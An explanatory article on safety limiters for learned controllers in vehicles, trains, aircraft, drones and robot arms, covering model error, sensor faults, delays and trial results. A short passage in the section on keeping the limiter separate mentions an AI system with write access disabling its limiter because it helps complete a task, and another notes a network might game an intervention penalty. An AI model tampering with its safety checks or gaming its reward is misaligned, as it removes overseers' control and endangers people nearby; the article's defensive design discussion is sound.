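Engineers can use the stopping-distance calculation for moving obstacles too. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a model of safe driving that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. For a car that follows another in the same lane, it sets the minimum gap at

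vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or at zero if the result is negative. The first three terms are familiar. The following car travels at speed *v*, may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time ρ, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The last term is the distance that the car in front, travelling at *v_f*, still covers if it brakes as hard as it can, at *b_f*.

If the car in front is stationary, the last term is zero. With a response time of 0.1 seconds, a following car at 20 m/s then needs 36.4 metres, the same distance that the one-cycle prediction gave for +3 m/s². If both cars travel at 20 m/s and the one in front can brake at 8 m/s², the gap can be as short as 11.4 metres. A response time of one second, which is closer to a human driver's, raises this minimum gap to 40.6 metres.

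To be safe, designers have to assume weak brakes for the following car and strong brakes for the car in front. If they assume the car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap grows from 11.4 to 16.4 metres. Physics alone can't determine how much braking to allow for, since a racing car can brake much harder than 10 m/s², but a gap large enough for that would encourage other drivers to cut in.

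RSS also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and places with limited visibility. The rules are meant to ensure that a car following them never causes a collision. This is weaker than ensuring that the car is never in one, since a car standing in a queue cannot stop a lorry from hitting it from behind.

### A freight train on a slope

A freight train's stopping distance is hard to predict because a slope can pull the train forward and its air brakes take time to reach full force, as the pressure has to travel along the train. In *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer started from a US government model that includes these effects as well as curves, rolling resistance and air drag. They gave a computer-checked proof that their controllers never let a train in this model pass the end of its authorised stretch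 of track.

Their simplest controller estimates the stopping distance as

vT + (a + s)T²/2 + (v + (a + s)T)²/(2(b − s))

where *a* is the strongest acceleration of the train, *b* its braking without the air brakes, and *s* the acceleration due to the steepest downhill slope that the railway permits. This is the vehicle's rule with a slope in it. The slope counts twice, since it adds to the acceleration during the cycle and weakens the braking afterwards. On a 5% slope, the vehicle at 20 m/s would need 39.6 metres instead of 36.4 before the limiter could allow +3 m/s².

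If the remaining track is longer than this estimate, the train may accelerate or brake freely for one cycle. Otherwise it has to brake. As with the vehicle, the proof rests on the remaining track being at least the braking distance after each cycle. Because the proof covers every choice within these bounds, the rule can limit the commands of an unverified controller.

This first estimate treats every metre of track as the steepest one, so trains would stop much too early. Kabra and colleagues improve it in steps:

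- They use the slope at the train's present position and a bound on how quickly the slope can change. This bound depends on how far the train travels, which depends on its speed, which depends on the slope. They break the circle by first calculating a crude upper bound on the speed from the steepest slope.
- They add the gradual build-up of the air brakes.
- They add resistance, which grows with speed. The exact solution involves trigonometric functions that a proof tool cannot handle in general, so they use a polynomial approximation. They apply it only where they can prove that it never underestimates the stopping distance, and return to the earlier estimate elsewhere.

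They then simulated a loaded train of about 75 cars at 60 mph (97 km/h) in a shallow valley and compared their verified controller with an existing one, which calculates the stopping distance by numerical simulation and adds a safety offset. The existing controller stopped the train 616 metres before the end of its authorised track, while the performance target is at most 305 metres. Without the offset, it braked too late and the train overran the end by 2.7 metres. The verified controller needed no offset and stopped the train 101 metres before the end.

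Without its offset, the existing method was off by a few metres in a stopping distance of almost 700 metres, and it underestimated the distance for only 19 of about 400 end points. But it could overestimate or underestimate depending on the track and the step size of the simulation, so engineers had to use one generous offset to cover all the errors.

### Errors on the safe side

The simplest model of the train is inaccurate but good enough to set a limit, because each of its simplifications makes the predicted stopping distance longer. It leaves out air brakes, curves and drag, and assumes the track always runs downhill. A model that ignored slopes would be just as simple, but it could predict too short a stopping distance on a downhill track and lead to a collision.

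A limiter's model can therefore be inaccurate in places, as long as it never predicts that the machine can recover from a state when it cannot. For the vehicle, the predicted stopping distance may be too long but not too short. If the designer assumes braking of 5 m/s² when the brakes can deliver 6, the model predicts a stopping distance of 40 metres from 20 m/s instead of 33.3. The limiter then starts braking for an obstacle 6.7 metres earlier than necessary, but the error makes no difference when the obstacle is 500 metres away.

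The safe direction for a model's error depends on the harm. Drag helps a vehicle to stop, so the vehicle's model can ignore it. But drag can also slow an aeroplane below its stall speed, and a model without it would predict too high a speed. If one machine faces both kinds of harm, its limiter may need two models that err in opposite directions. RSS similarly assumes weak brakes for one car and strong brakes for the other.

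In the F-16 tests, the model was slightly wrong in the unsafe direction. In the model, the load follows the command with a delay but never overshoots it. Singletary and colleagues therefore limited the load by clipping the command to between 0.2 and 4 g, without predicting a back-up manoeuvre. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. The excess was harmless there, and a slightly lower maximum command would have prevented it. But if a vehicle plans to stop with no distance to spare, brakes even slightly weaker than the model's *b* would cause a collision.

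## What if the limiter's model, sensors or timing are wrong?

The limiter's model assumes that the vehicle can brake at 6 m/s², but on a slippery road the tyres may allow only 4 m/s². At 36 metres from the obstacle and 20 m/s, the limiter still allows an acceleration of +1.96 m/s², because its model predicts that the vehicle can then just stop in time. One cycle later, the vehicle is 34 metres away and travelling at 20.2 m/s. The fallback controller brakes fully, but at 4 m/s² the vehicle still hits the obstacle at 11.7 m/s (42 km/h).

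The last command contributed little to the collision. Even if full braking had begun at 36 metres, the vehicle would have hit the obstacle at 10.6 m/s, because stopping from 20 m/s now takes 50 metres. The vehicle had left the true safe set long before then, but the limiter still calculated that it had 2.7 metres to spare.

### Planning for the worst road

The designer can assume a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² on every road. At a steady 20 m/s, the limiter then has to start braking 52 metres from the obstacle, even on a dry road, where 35.3 metres would be enough.

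Braking can be even weaker than 4 m/s². A car's strongest braking is roughly the road's friction coefficient multiplied by gravity, 9.8 m/s². *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) simulates lane-keeping with coefficients of 0.8 to 0.9 for dry roads, 0.5 to 0.6 for wet ones and 0.3 to 0.4 for icy ones. An icy road allows about 3 to 4 m/s². Black ice with a coefficient of 0.25 allows about 2.5 m/s², and the limiter would have to start braking 84 metres away.

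For smaller errors, a designer can add a margin to the barrier condition. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses the form

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ)h

where γ applies to one cycle. If the model never overestimates the next *h* by more than *c*, the true *h* meets the original condition.

The margin *c* can cover a gust of wind or a rounding error, but not braking that is weaker than modelled. On the slippery road, one cycle of full braking from 20 m/s leaves *h* about 66 centimetres below the model's prediction. With *c* set to 66 centimetres, the limiter intervenes slightly earlier, but *h* keeps falling under full braking and soon no command satisfies the condition. The designer has to define *h* using the weaker braking.

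Robot experiments show that margins are needed but can still fail. In *ORN-CBF* (2025), modelling errors and sensor noise occasionally pushed a ground robot's barrier function slightly below zero, and a small buffer zone prevented collisions. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), Mestres, Werner and colleagues sent a four-legged robot along a sloping ramp covered with slippery plates. A limiter that assumed no disturbance consistently let the robot slide past the sideways limit. The researchers then recorded 5,000 steps on the course and built the measured disturbances into the limiter. This kept the robot within the limit in four of five runs, but that is a small sample, and the runs used the same ramp that supplied the data.

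In simulation, the methods with fewer violations generally ran out of permitted commands at smaller disturbances. One ran out when the sideways disturbance had a standard deviation of 3 centimetres per step, while another did not until 21 centimetres. Mestres and colleagues note that if the size of a disturbance has no upper bound, as in the normal distribution, the machine will eventually leave the safe set under any controller. A limiter can then offer only a probability of staying safe for a limited time.

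### Measuring the grip while driving

A limiter can be less cautious if it estimates the uncertain quantity during operation. The limiter in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) estimates unknown parameters, including how strongly the machine responds to its actuators. It uses the current estimate to predict a back-up manoeuvre, and tightens its safety conditions by a certified bound on the estimate's error. With this method, the vehicle's limiter would start with a braking value of 4 m/s² and raise it only as far as the measurements justify.

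The limiter's starting assumption about friction can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues combine the previous estimate of friction with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose the limiter starts at 0.9, for a dry road, and the sensors repeatedly measure 0.35. If the starting estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3 and each measurement has one of 0.05, the estimate drops to 0.36 after one measurement. If the standard deviations are swapped, the first measurement lowers the estimate only to 0.89, and it takes 162 measurements to reach 0.45. At ten measurements a second, the vehicle would drive on ice for 16 seconds with a badly wrong model.

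Wang and colleagues tested a wrong starting estimate of road friction by having a user tell the system that an icy road was dry. Different language models turned this claim into starting values of 0.82 to 0.90. The final estimates were about 0.35, and the simulated car stayed safe in 94% to 100% of runs.

A limiter can't estimate the grip of a road the car hasn't reached. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car approaching obstacles on a patch of black ice at 10 m/s. The friction estimate dropped from 1.0 to 0.25 only when the car was on the ice. With full braking as the only fallback, four limiters failed in 62% to 78% of 100 trials. The simulated car brakes only with its rear wheels, so these figures probably overstate the danger for an ordinary car, but the problem of detecting the ice too late would remain.

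Kim and colleagues' own limiter could brake, change lanes in either direction or follow the main controller. It had no failures, but there were never more than two obstacles across the three lanes, so a lane was always free.

The edge of a slippery patch is hard to locate even when the data is processed after the drive. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) describes a method for estimating friction from such data. In simulation, its estimates followed the true friction closely but were less accurate where the surface changed, because there were few data points there. Gentle driving also provides little information about friction. If a vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² without slipping, we know the road can support at least 2 m/s², but not whether it can support 6 m/s².

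### Staying within conditions the model covers

The operator can also restrict where and how the machine runs. Engineers call the permitted conditions its operational design domain. The vehicle might be limited to dry roads, or to a lower speed in winter. If its sensors have a range of 52 metres, it can safely travel at 20 m/s on a road that allows braking of 4 m/s², but would have to slow to 15.7 m/s on black ice.

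Kim and colleagues' results show how much such a restriction can reduce speed. In a separate test with six fixed arrangements of obstacles, limiters that could only brake passed at no more than 2.75 m/s. The limiter with several manoeuvres passed at 10 m/s, the highest speed tested.

A restriction helps only if something detects that the machine is about to leave the permitted conditions. A thermometer can warn of frost but can't locate a patch of ice. In *Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation*, Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues (2025) predict grip from images of the road surface and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. This could let the limiter slow the vehicle before it reaches the ice. But the limiter would then depend on a learned model, the kind of component it is supposed to guard against.

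### Can a limiter do without machine learning?

Bloomfield and Rushby turn this dependence into a general argument about guards, their word for limiters and similar components:

1. A guard can judge a command only against a model of the machine's surroundings.
2. In many systems, only machine learning can build that model from the sensor data.
3. Nobody can yet provide strong assurance that a learned perception system is accurate.

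A limiter that relies on the same perception system as the controller may share the weakness it was meant to protect against, because it can check every command correctly against wrong data. If that system misses a pedestrian, neither the controller nor the limiter will account for the pedestrian.

The first premise holds for collisions but has exceptions, such as a torque cap that protects a gearbox whatever is happening around it. The third premise is well supported at present. To assure perception in the conventional way, engineers would need to specify what the model must represent and how accurately, and such specifications usually don't exist. Researchers can prove that small changes to an image won't alter a network's output, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that these proofs haven't scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car. Such a proof also wouldn't show that the original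 output was correct.

The second premise depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | What the limiter must know | Can simple sensing supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone leaves its permitted airspace | Position | Yes, from conventional navigation |
| A tank overflows | Liquid level | Yes |
| The vehicle hits an obstacle straight ahead | Distance and speed | Largely, with some false alarms |
| The vehicle reaches black ice | Grip further along the road | Not reliably |
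| A pedestrian steps into the lane | Where the pedestrian will go | Only with very cautious assumptions |
| The vehicle blocks an ambulance | What is happening at the scene | No |

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but classified her in turn as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, and these changes kept its software from establishing where she was heading. A limiter doesn't need to classify objects this way. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a safety system could treat everything as an unnamed object and surround it with a cautious safety zone.

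But this makes the limiter much more intrusive. The vehicle takes 3.3 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, and a pedestrian can walk five metres in that time. A limiter designed for the possibility that any pedestrian might turn towards the road would brake for people well back on the pavement. An unidentified object may be an empty cardboard box, and braking hard for it could cause a rear-end crash.

Bloomfield and Rushby respond to their own argument partly by suggesting an easier task, such as driving a shuttle bus on a dedicated track, which needs much less perception than driving in traffic. On ordinary roads, a conventional emergency braking system could serve as a crude guard. They cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. Tests by the American Automobile Association found existing emergency brakes somewhat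 effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at junctions.

They also report the counterargument that the many causes of accidents matter little at the last second, because the only possible responses are braking and swerving. The black-ice simulation partly supports this. Three manoeuvres were enough, but the limiter depended on perception to identify the free lane.

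Their preferred designs therefore use several layers. Diverse learned perception systems contribute to one model of the surroundings, a guard checks commands against that model, and a conventional system serves as a backup to both. The assurance comes from the backup, and the learned layers only have to make its abrupt interventions rare. Nuclear plants similarly combine a control system, a limitation system and a shutdown system.

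A system could also have several backups for different conditions. In dense traffic, radar with emergency braking may work best. On a motorway, a camera system without machine learning could look further ahead and reduce speed. A detector would have to recognise which conditions apply, and Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as a simpler task that engineers might be able to assure.

This answers the argument where a crude backup covers the serious hazards, as it does for the drone in its block of airspace and for a vehicle on a fenced track. On a city street, the backup leaves out too many hazards, so safety still depends partly on learned perception.

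### When several sensors fail together

Combining different kinds of sensor helps most when they fail for different physical reasons, as when radar works in fog that blocks a camera's view. Combining them helps much less when the scene itself is confusing. In a San Francisco accident, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under a Cruise self-driving car, which then dragged the victim for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set would have included such a case, so several learned systems could all misinterpret it.

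Identical sensors are even more vulnerable, because one cause can affect all of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Many Airbus airliners limit the pilot with a protection function that lowers the nose if the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Three probes measure this angle. On 5 November 2014, ice blocked two of the three on an Airbus A321, according to AIN's *Airbus AD Revisited* (2015). The aircraft pitched down and descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the crew regained control.

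If two of three probes freeze at the same angle, a majority vote rejects the one that still works. The European aviation regulator, EASA (2014), warned that pilots might be unable to counteract the resulting nose-down command even with the sidestick fully back. The US regulator, the FAA, responded in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* by requiring an emergency procedure for the crews of related models.

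Redundancy also doesn't always protect against a single faulty unit. In 2008, one of three units that supplied flight data on a Qantas Airbus A330 began to send brief false values. According to the official Australian report, the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight computers pitched the aircraft down two minutes later in response to false angle readings. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. The unit had not marked its data as invalid. The manufacturer's safety assessment had not fully considered frequent spikes of this kind, according to the investigators' findings in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*.

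Both aircraft were flying normally until the limiter intervened. Simply making a limiter more sensitive is therefore no remedy for bad sensors.

The Bureau of Indian Standards report describes comparing the measurements with a mathematical model of the system, which doesn't need another sensor. At 20 m/s the vehicle travels two metres per cycle, so the distance to a stationary obstacle can't fall by 15 metres between two readings, and the limiter could reject such a reading as a spike. But the drop is real if another car has cut in, and the vehicle travels another four metres while the limiter waits for two more readings to confirm it.

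### Late commands and worn brakes

The limiter's figure of 35.3 metres at a steady 20 m/s includes two metres for a single cycle. If its computer stalls at that distance and misses two more cycles, the vehicle coasts for 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1, then hits the obstacle at 6.9 m/s despite full braking. The impact is harder if the actuators hold the last command they received. If that command was +3 m/s², which the limiter can pass at 36.4 metres, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 8.6 m/s.

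One remedy is a timer in the brake unit that applies the brakes when no new command arrives, but a brief communication fault can then stop the vehicle in the middle of traffic. The designer can instead plan for a delay of 0.3 seconds, which raises the distance at steady speed to 39.3 metres.

More elaborate limiters are more likely to respond late. In Kim and colleagues' black-ice trials, the methods' average computing times ranged from 0.2 to 494 milliseconds per step. The slowest method had no failures in the simulation, but a vehicle moving at 20 m/s would travel almost ten metres during each computation. Kim and colleagues' own method also had no failures and took 6 milliseconds. These are averages, and a real limiter has to meet its deadline even in its slowest cycle.

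Some limiters tolerate hardly any delay. In *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026), a limiter kept an aircraft's pitch rate within bounds, but while it was intervening, the control loop's phase margin approached 0° and its gain margin approached 0 dB. These margins measure how much more delay and how much stronger a response the loop can take before it becomes unstable. With both close to zero, a slightly slower computer or a slightly more responsive actuator could set off oscillations. A designer therefore has to check how the aircraft behaves with the limiter active, as well as whether each command satisfies the limiter's condition.

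Worn actuators have the same effect as a slippery road. If the vehicle's brakes can deliver only 5 m/s², it needs 42 metres at steady speed instead of 35.3. The limiter can compare the commanded deceleration with the measured one and adjust its model without knowing whether the brakes or the road caused the difference. A regular full-braking test detects gradual wear, but it can't rule out a sudden failure such as a burst brake hose.

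### Hazards the model leaves out

A limiter can have an accurate model, good sensors and a fast computer and still miss a hazard that its designers left out. The vehicle's model includes the distance to an obstacle ahead, but not a person under the car. If someone were trapped there and the road in front were clear, as in the Cruise accident, *h* would be large and the limiter would let the car drive on.

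Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, attribute this problem to the open world in which vehicles operate and separate it from problems specific to AI. Developers can't foresee every situation, however they build the system, so replacing the neural network with hand-written code would not make the list of hazards complete. Nolte and colleagues call for operators to monitor vehicles in use and update the design assumptions when evidence contradicts them. In severe cases, this means grounding the fleet until engineers have dealt with the problem. Monitoring does little to protect the first person harmed by an unforeseen hazard.

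Each added hazard brings another constraint, and the constraints may conflict. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that in the expert systems of the 1980s, rules that were reasonable individually could be inconsistent together. For example, when a car close behind limits braking to 2 m/s², the vehicle has to start braking 102 metres from an obstacle, but the obstacle may appear much closer than that.

A designer can rank the constraints in advance, giving priority to avoiding the more severe collision. The limiter can then choose an action in every case, but that action may still cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car that must either hit a vehicle crossing against the lights or swerve into pedestrians on the pavement. Minimising injuries and protecting the car's passengers may lead to different choices, and the designer can't use physics to decide which principle should prevail.

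Some conflicts disappear when the limiter has more manoeuvres available. Kim and colleagues simulated a hospital robot with a top speed of 2.85 m/s in a corridor where stretchers approached at 3 m/s. The stretchers filled the corridor, so the robot would collide with them whether it stopped or retreated. With limiters that had a single fallback, the robot completed at most 14% of 100 trials. Kim and colleagues' limiter could also send the robot into a side room until the stretchers had passed, and with it the robot completed 86%. In another 12%, the robot collided or the limiter found no permitted command.

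### Keeping the limiter separate

A fault that disables the learned controller shouldn't also disable the limiter. If both run on the same computer, a crash or a power cut can stop both. Separate computers help little if they share a power supply or use the same faulty software library. In its report, the Bureau of Indian Standards asks designers who use AI in a monitor to justify how independent the monitor is of the system it checks.

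Complete separation is rarely possible. The vehicle's network, limiter and fallback controller all act through the same brakes, so a brake failure defeats all three. A second braking system adds weight, cost and maintenance, and may share a weakness with the first, since both depend on the grip of the same four tyres.

The limiter also needs protection against unauthorised changes. Anyone who can alter its thresholds, model or software can disable it without touching the network. An AI system with write access to the limiter's settings can do the same, either by mistake or because it helps complete its task. The network in the vehicle doesn't need this access, and designers can prevent it by giving the limiter its own protected memory and requiring separate authorisation for updates.

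A limiter with intact software can still fail if someone falsifies its measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby cite small stickers that make a learned classifier misread a traffic sign. A limiter that takes its speed limit from that classifier would enforce the wrong limit. Checking the reading against an independent source, such as a stored map, could reveal the discrepancy, but the map may be out of date, so the limiter would need a rule for which source to trust. Taking the lower of the two speed limits is the cautious choice, but an attacker could then slow traffic by making the classifier read too low a limit.

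## What have trials with learned controllers shown?

In the most informative trials, researchers run the same learned controller on the same task twice, first with direct access to the actuators and then through a limiter. They count completed tasks as well as collisions, because a robot that never moved would avoid collisions without doing its task. Some also report how often the limiter intervened.

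### Robot arms around obstacles

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested a command limiter on a real robot arm in a laboratory. The controllers were π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.5 from Nvidia. Both are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. The limiter used a barrier function to keep the end of the arm away from the obstacle, and sent the arm the safe command closest to the one the network had issued.

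Without the limiter, the arm hit the obstacle in all 80 runs, although it completed the task in 36 of them. With the limiter, it never hit the obstacle, but it completed the task in only 18. The limiter had pushed the arm into positions missing from the training data, and the network often failed to continue the task from there.

Each network had learned from 200 human demonstrations, nearly all of which took the direct path. The researchers then kept the limiter the same and retrained the networks on 200 demonstrations, 150 of which were more varied. In one version, the arm took curved or sideways paths with no obstacle present, and in the other, it went over or around an obstacle.

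| Tasks completed, in 20 runs each | No limiter | Limiter | Limiter, varied paths | Limiter, detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Runs with a collision | All | None | None | None |

Most of the lost performance therefore came from training. The table covers 240 runs with a limiter, none of which had a collision. If the runs were independent, the true collision rate could still be about 1%.

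Huang and colleagues also tested the limiter with obstacles of new sizes, shapes and positions, and it again prevented every collision. Although these obstacles were new to the network, the limiter handled them as before, by measuring each one with a depth camera and applying the same formula.

Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) tested a limiter on a harder task in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*. The hazard could move, and the limiter had to keep not only the gripper but also the arm's wrist and forearm away from it. They simulated six patterns of hazard motion, including one in which the hazard stayed still, with 624 runs for each, and again used π0.5 as the controller.

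The limiter reduced the share of runs in which the arm disturbed the hazard from 65.6% to 27.3%, counting even a one-millimetre movement as a disturbance. The share of runs with contact with the hazard fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. The arm completed about as many tasks with the limiter (61.4%) as without it (62.9%), and the share completed without disturbing the hazard rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. The limiter changed about a quarter of the commands.

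The camera located the hazard with an average error of about five centimetres, but this error appears to explain only a small part of the remaining collisions. In tests with a hazard that moved 30 centimetres away, the arm disturbed the hazard in 22.4% of runs with camera tracking and in 18.4% when the simulator supplied the hazard's exact shape and motion.

Better perception would therefore have prevented less than a fifth of these collisions. The limiter also predicted the arm's motion only approximately and left the hazard's speed out of its constraint. When it found no safe command, it sent the network's original command, because it had no fallback controller.

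One kind of failure came from perception and does not show in the averages. A language model named the object to protect, and in six of 624 runs it named the wrong one, so the limiter guarded that object instead.

Agarwal and Raghunathan also tried their limiter on a small physical arm, with 16 runs in each condition. With the limiter, the arm touched the hazard in three runs instead of 11 and completed 11 tasks instead of 13. A person carried the hazard, so the two sets of runs were not identical, but the difference in contacts is large enough to take seriously.

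### Replacing, projecting or masking

Both teams added the limiter to a network that had already learned its task. A limiter can also be present during reinforcement learning, in which the controller learns by trial and error. The training algorithm gives each outcome a numerical reward and adjusts the network to increase the reward.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways to keep a learned controller safe. Replacement swaps an unsafe command for a safe one, chosen at random or by a fallback controller. Projection sends the safe command nearest to the unsafe one. Masking lets the network choose only from safe commands. All three used the same safe set. The researchers tested them on balancing a simulated pendulum and holding a simulated drone in position, and trained each combination of method and task with five algorithms and ten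 random starting points.

None of the three methods allowed a safety violation. Unprotected controllers kept violating the constraints even after training had settled. On the drone task, the replacement method had the highest average reward and intervened least.

Projection changes each command as little as possible, but it did worse because it leaves the machine at the edge of the safe set. For the vehicle 36 metres from the obstacle, the nearest safe command left full braking as the only safe command in the next cycle. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row left very few safe commands. Small numerical errors could then leave the calculation without a solution.

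Masking works well if the controller chooses from a short list of commands, because the limiter can remove the unsafe ones. For continuous commands, the researchers' method shrank the full range around its centre. At 36 metres, the vehicle can safely use any command between −6 and +1.96 m/s². The full range is −6 to +3, so the largest safe range with the same centre is −4.96 to +1.96, which rules out the hardest braking. One cycle later, −6 may be the only safe command, in which case no safe range has that centre.

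Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement as the easiest method for continuous commands, but consider projection reasonable for a team that already has a barrier function. Their results are limited evidence for a general ranking because both tasks have six or fewer state variables. They also call for tests on more complex machines.

### Safer exploration

A controller that learns by trial and error has to make errors, which is a serious drawback on a real machine. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how many of these errors a limiter prevents. They trained controllers to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight, with and without a limiter called a predictive safety filter. The drone violated a constraint in 82.8% of training steps without the filter, and in 0.22% with it when every training run started from a state the filter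 could handle. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed a constraint slightly when it would otherwise have found no solution.

The protected controllers also passed a score of 200 out of 250 after 2.5 times fewer training steps, because they didn't spend time learning about states the drone should never enter. But each step took about five times as long to compute. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) likewise reports that training with a filter typically takes longer than adding one afterwards. The two effects may cancel out in a simulator, where steps are easy to run, but needing fewer steps matters much more on a physical drone.

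### Which command gets the credit?

Suppose the vehicle's network commands +3 m/s² close to the obstacle, the limiter sends −6 m/s² instead, and the vehicle stops safely. The training algorithm has to record a command along with this good result. If it records +3, the network may learn that accelerating towards obstacles works well. Recording −6 would be accurate, but that command came from the limiter, not the network.

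Whether to record the network's command or the limiter's matters more for some algorithms than for others. On-policy algorithms assume that the current version of the network produced all the commands they learn from, while off-policy algorithms can also learn from commands chosen by something else. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, recording the limiter's command clearly harmed PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm. Across all five algorithms, recording the limiter's command improved performance with projection but reduced it with replacement, probably because replacement changes the command more.

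The best solution in the researchers' tests was to record the network's own command and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the limiter intervened. This gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. Even a constant penalty helped. The researchers warn that a penalty may need careful tuning on other tasks, and that a network might find an unintended way to avoid it.

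The kind of limiter also affects what the network can learn. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers on a pendulum and on two versions of a spacecraft docking task. Training produced better controllers when the limiter switched to a fallback controller than when it sent the nearest safe command. The researchers attribute this to the switching limiter waiting until the last moment to intervene, which gives the network more varied experience. The result fits the advantage of replacement over projection, although the two studies used different tasks.

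### Does the controller come to rely on the limiter?

A network trained with a limiter may never learn to avoid danger, because the limiter always does it. Hamilton and colleagues checked for this by testing each finished controller 100 times with the limiter switched on and 100 times with it off. The spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of its target at no more than 0.2 m/s. These are the results for PPO with a limiter that simulates the fallback's path:

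| Docking task and training | Success, limiter on | Success, limiter off |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions, penalty for interventions | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, the controllers relied heavily on the limiter, and the penalty only partly reduced this reliance. In three dimensions, the penalised controllers did just as well without the limiter. On the pendulum, there was no sign of reliance. Identically trained controllers could also differ depending on their random starting point, so a developer can't infer from the training method whether a particular network will depend on its limiter. Finding out requires a test with the limiter off, preferably in a simulator.

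The size of the penalty may explain some of these differences. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the square of the limiter's correction and varied its weight:

| Weight of the penalty | Score with the limiter (of 250) | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the drone could hardly fly its course without the limiter. With a penalty weight of 10, it scored equally well with or without the limiter, and less than 2% below the best score. Larger penalties also made the commands smoother, because the network stopped pushing against the limits.

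The scores in the last column measure only how closely the drone followed its path. Every controller in the study, including those with the largest penalties, still violated constraints without the limiter, and none did with it on. The limiter may therefore still be necessary for safety once a network performs well without it.

Other attempts to remove the limiter after training have the same weakness. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains groups of simulated robots to imitate a filter's corrections so that they can operate without it. Among the robots that control their own acceleration, only the two variants trained without this imitation collided, which is encouraging, but these tests used the training scenes. When Huang and colleagues switched off the limiter for their π0.5 networks with varied training, the arm avoided the obstacle in 65% to 80% of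 runs with familiar obstacles and 35% to 50% of runs with unfamiliar ones.

If the limiter will stay in place, reliance on it matters less, and training without it can lower performance. In the drone simulation, controllers trained without a limiter or penalty scored 222 without the limiter but only 200 once the researchers added it. Part of this loss was unavoidable because the figure of eight extended slightly beyond the permitted area, but controllers trained with the limiter scored up to 214 under the same restriction. *FAITH* (2026), which uses a learned filter, also found that performance fell if the controller's training had not included the filter's effect.

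A limiter can also override the learned controller most of the time. In one version of a pendulum task in *Learning When to Act* (2026), it did so in 80.6% of steps, and the whole system amounted to a standard hand-designed controller. A developer who looked only at how well the pendulum stayed up would not have noticed this.

Hamilton and colleagues found that, when controllers were tested without a limiter, the most consistently good ones had also trained without one and received a penalty for each violation. When mistakes in a simulator do no harm, letting the network make them may teach it better than preventing them with a limiter.

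### Flights and operating plant

After simulations, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew five controllers on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone. Each controller made five flights with the limiter on. The one trained without a limiter or penalty scored 263.5 out of 375 for following its path. The best one trained with the limiter scored 316.1, or 20% more.

The limiter may account for only a little of the improvement, though. A controller trained without it, but with a penalty for violating constraints, scored 311.7, so a suitable penalty alone could produce most of the improvement. Training with the limiter did reduce violations, from 14.3% of training steps for that controller to 6.3% for the best one.

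The limiter's model also fitted the real drone less well than the simulated one. The largest difference between a predicted and a measured state was 0.127, compared with 0.021 in the earlier simulation. Designing for an error of 0.127 would have made the limiter very cautious, and many of the large errors were outliers, so the researchers designed it for 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations. This was reasonable, but it meant that the limiter's mathematical guarantee did not cover the worst errors they had measured.

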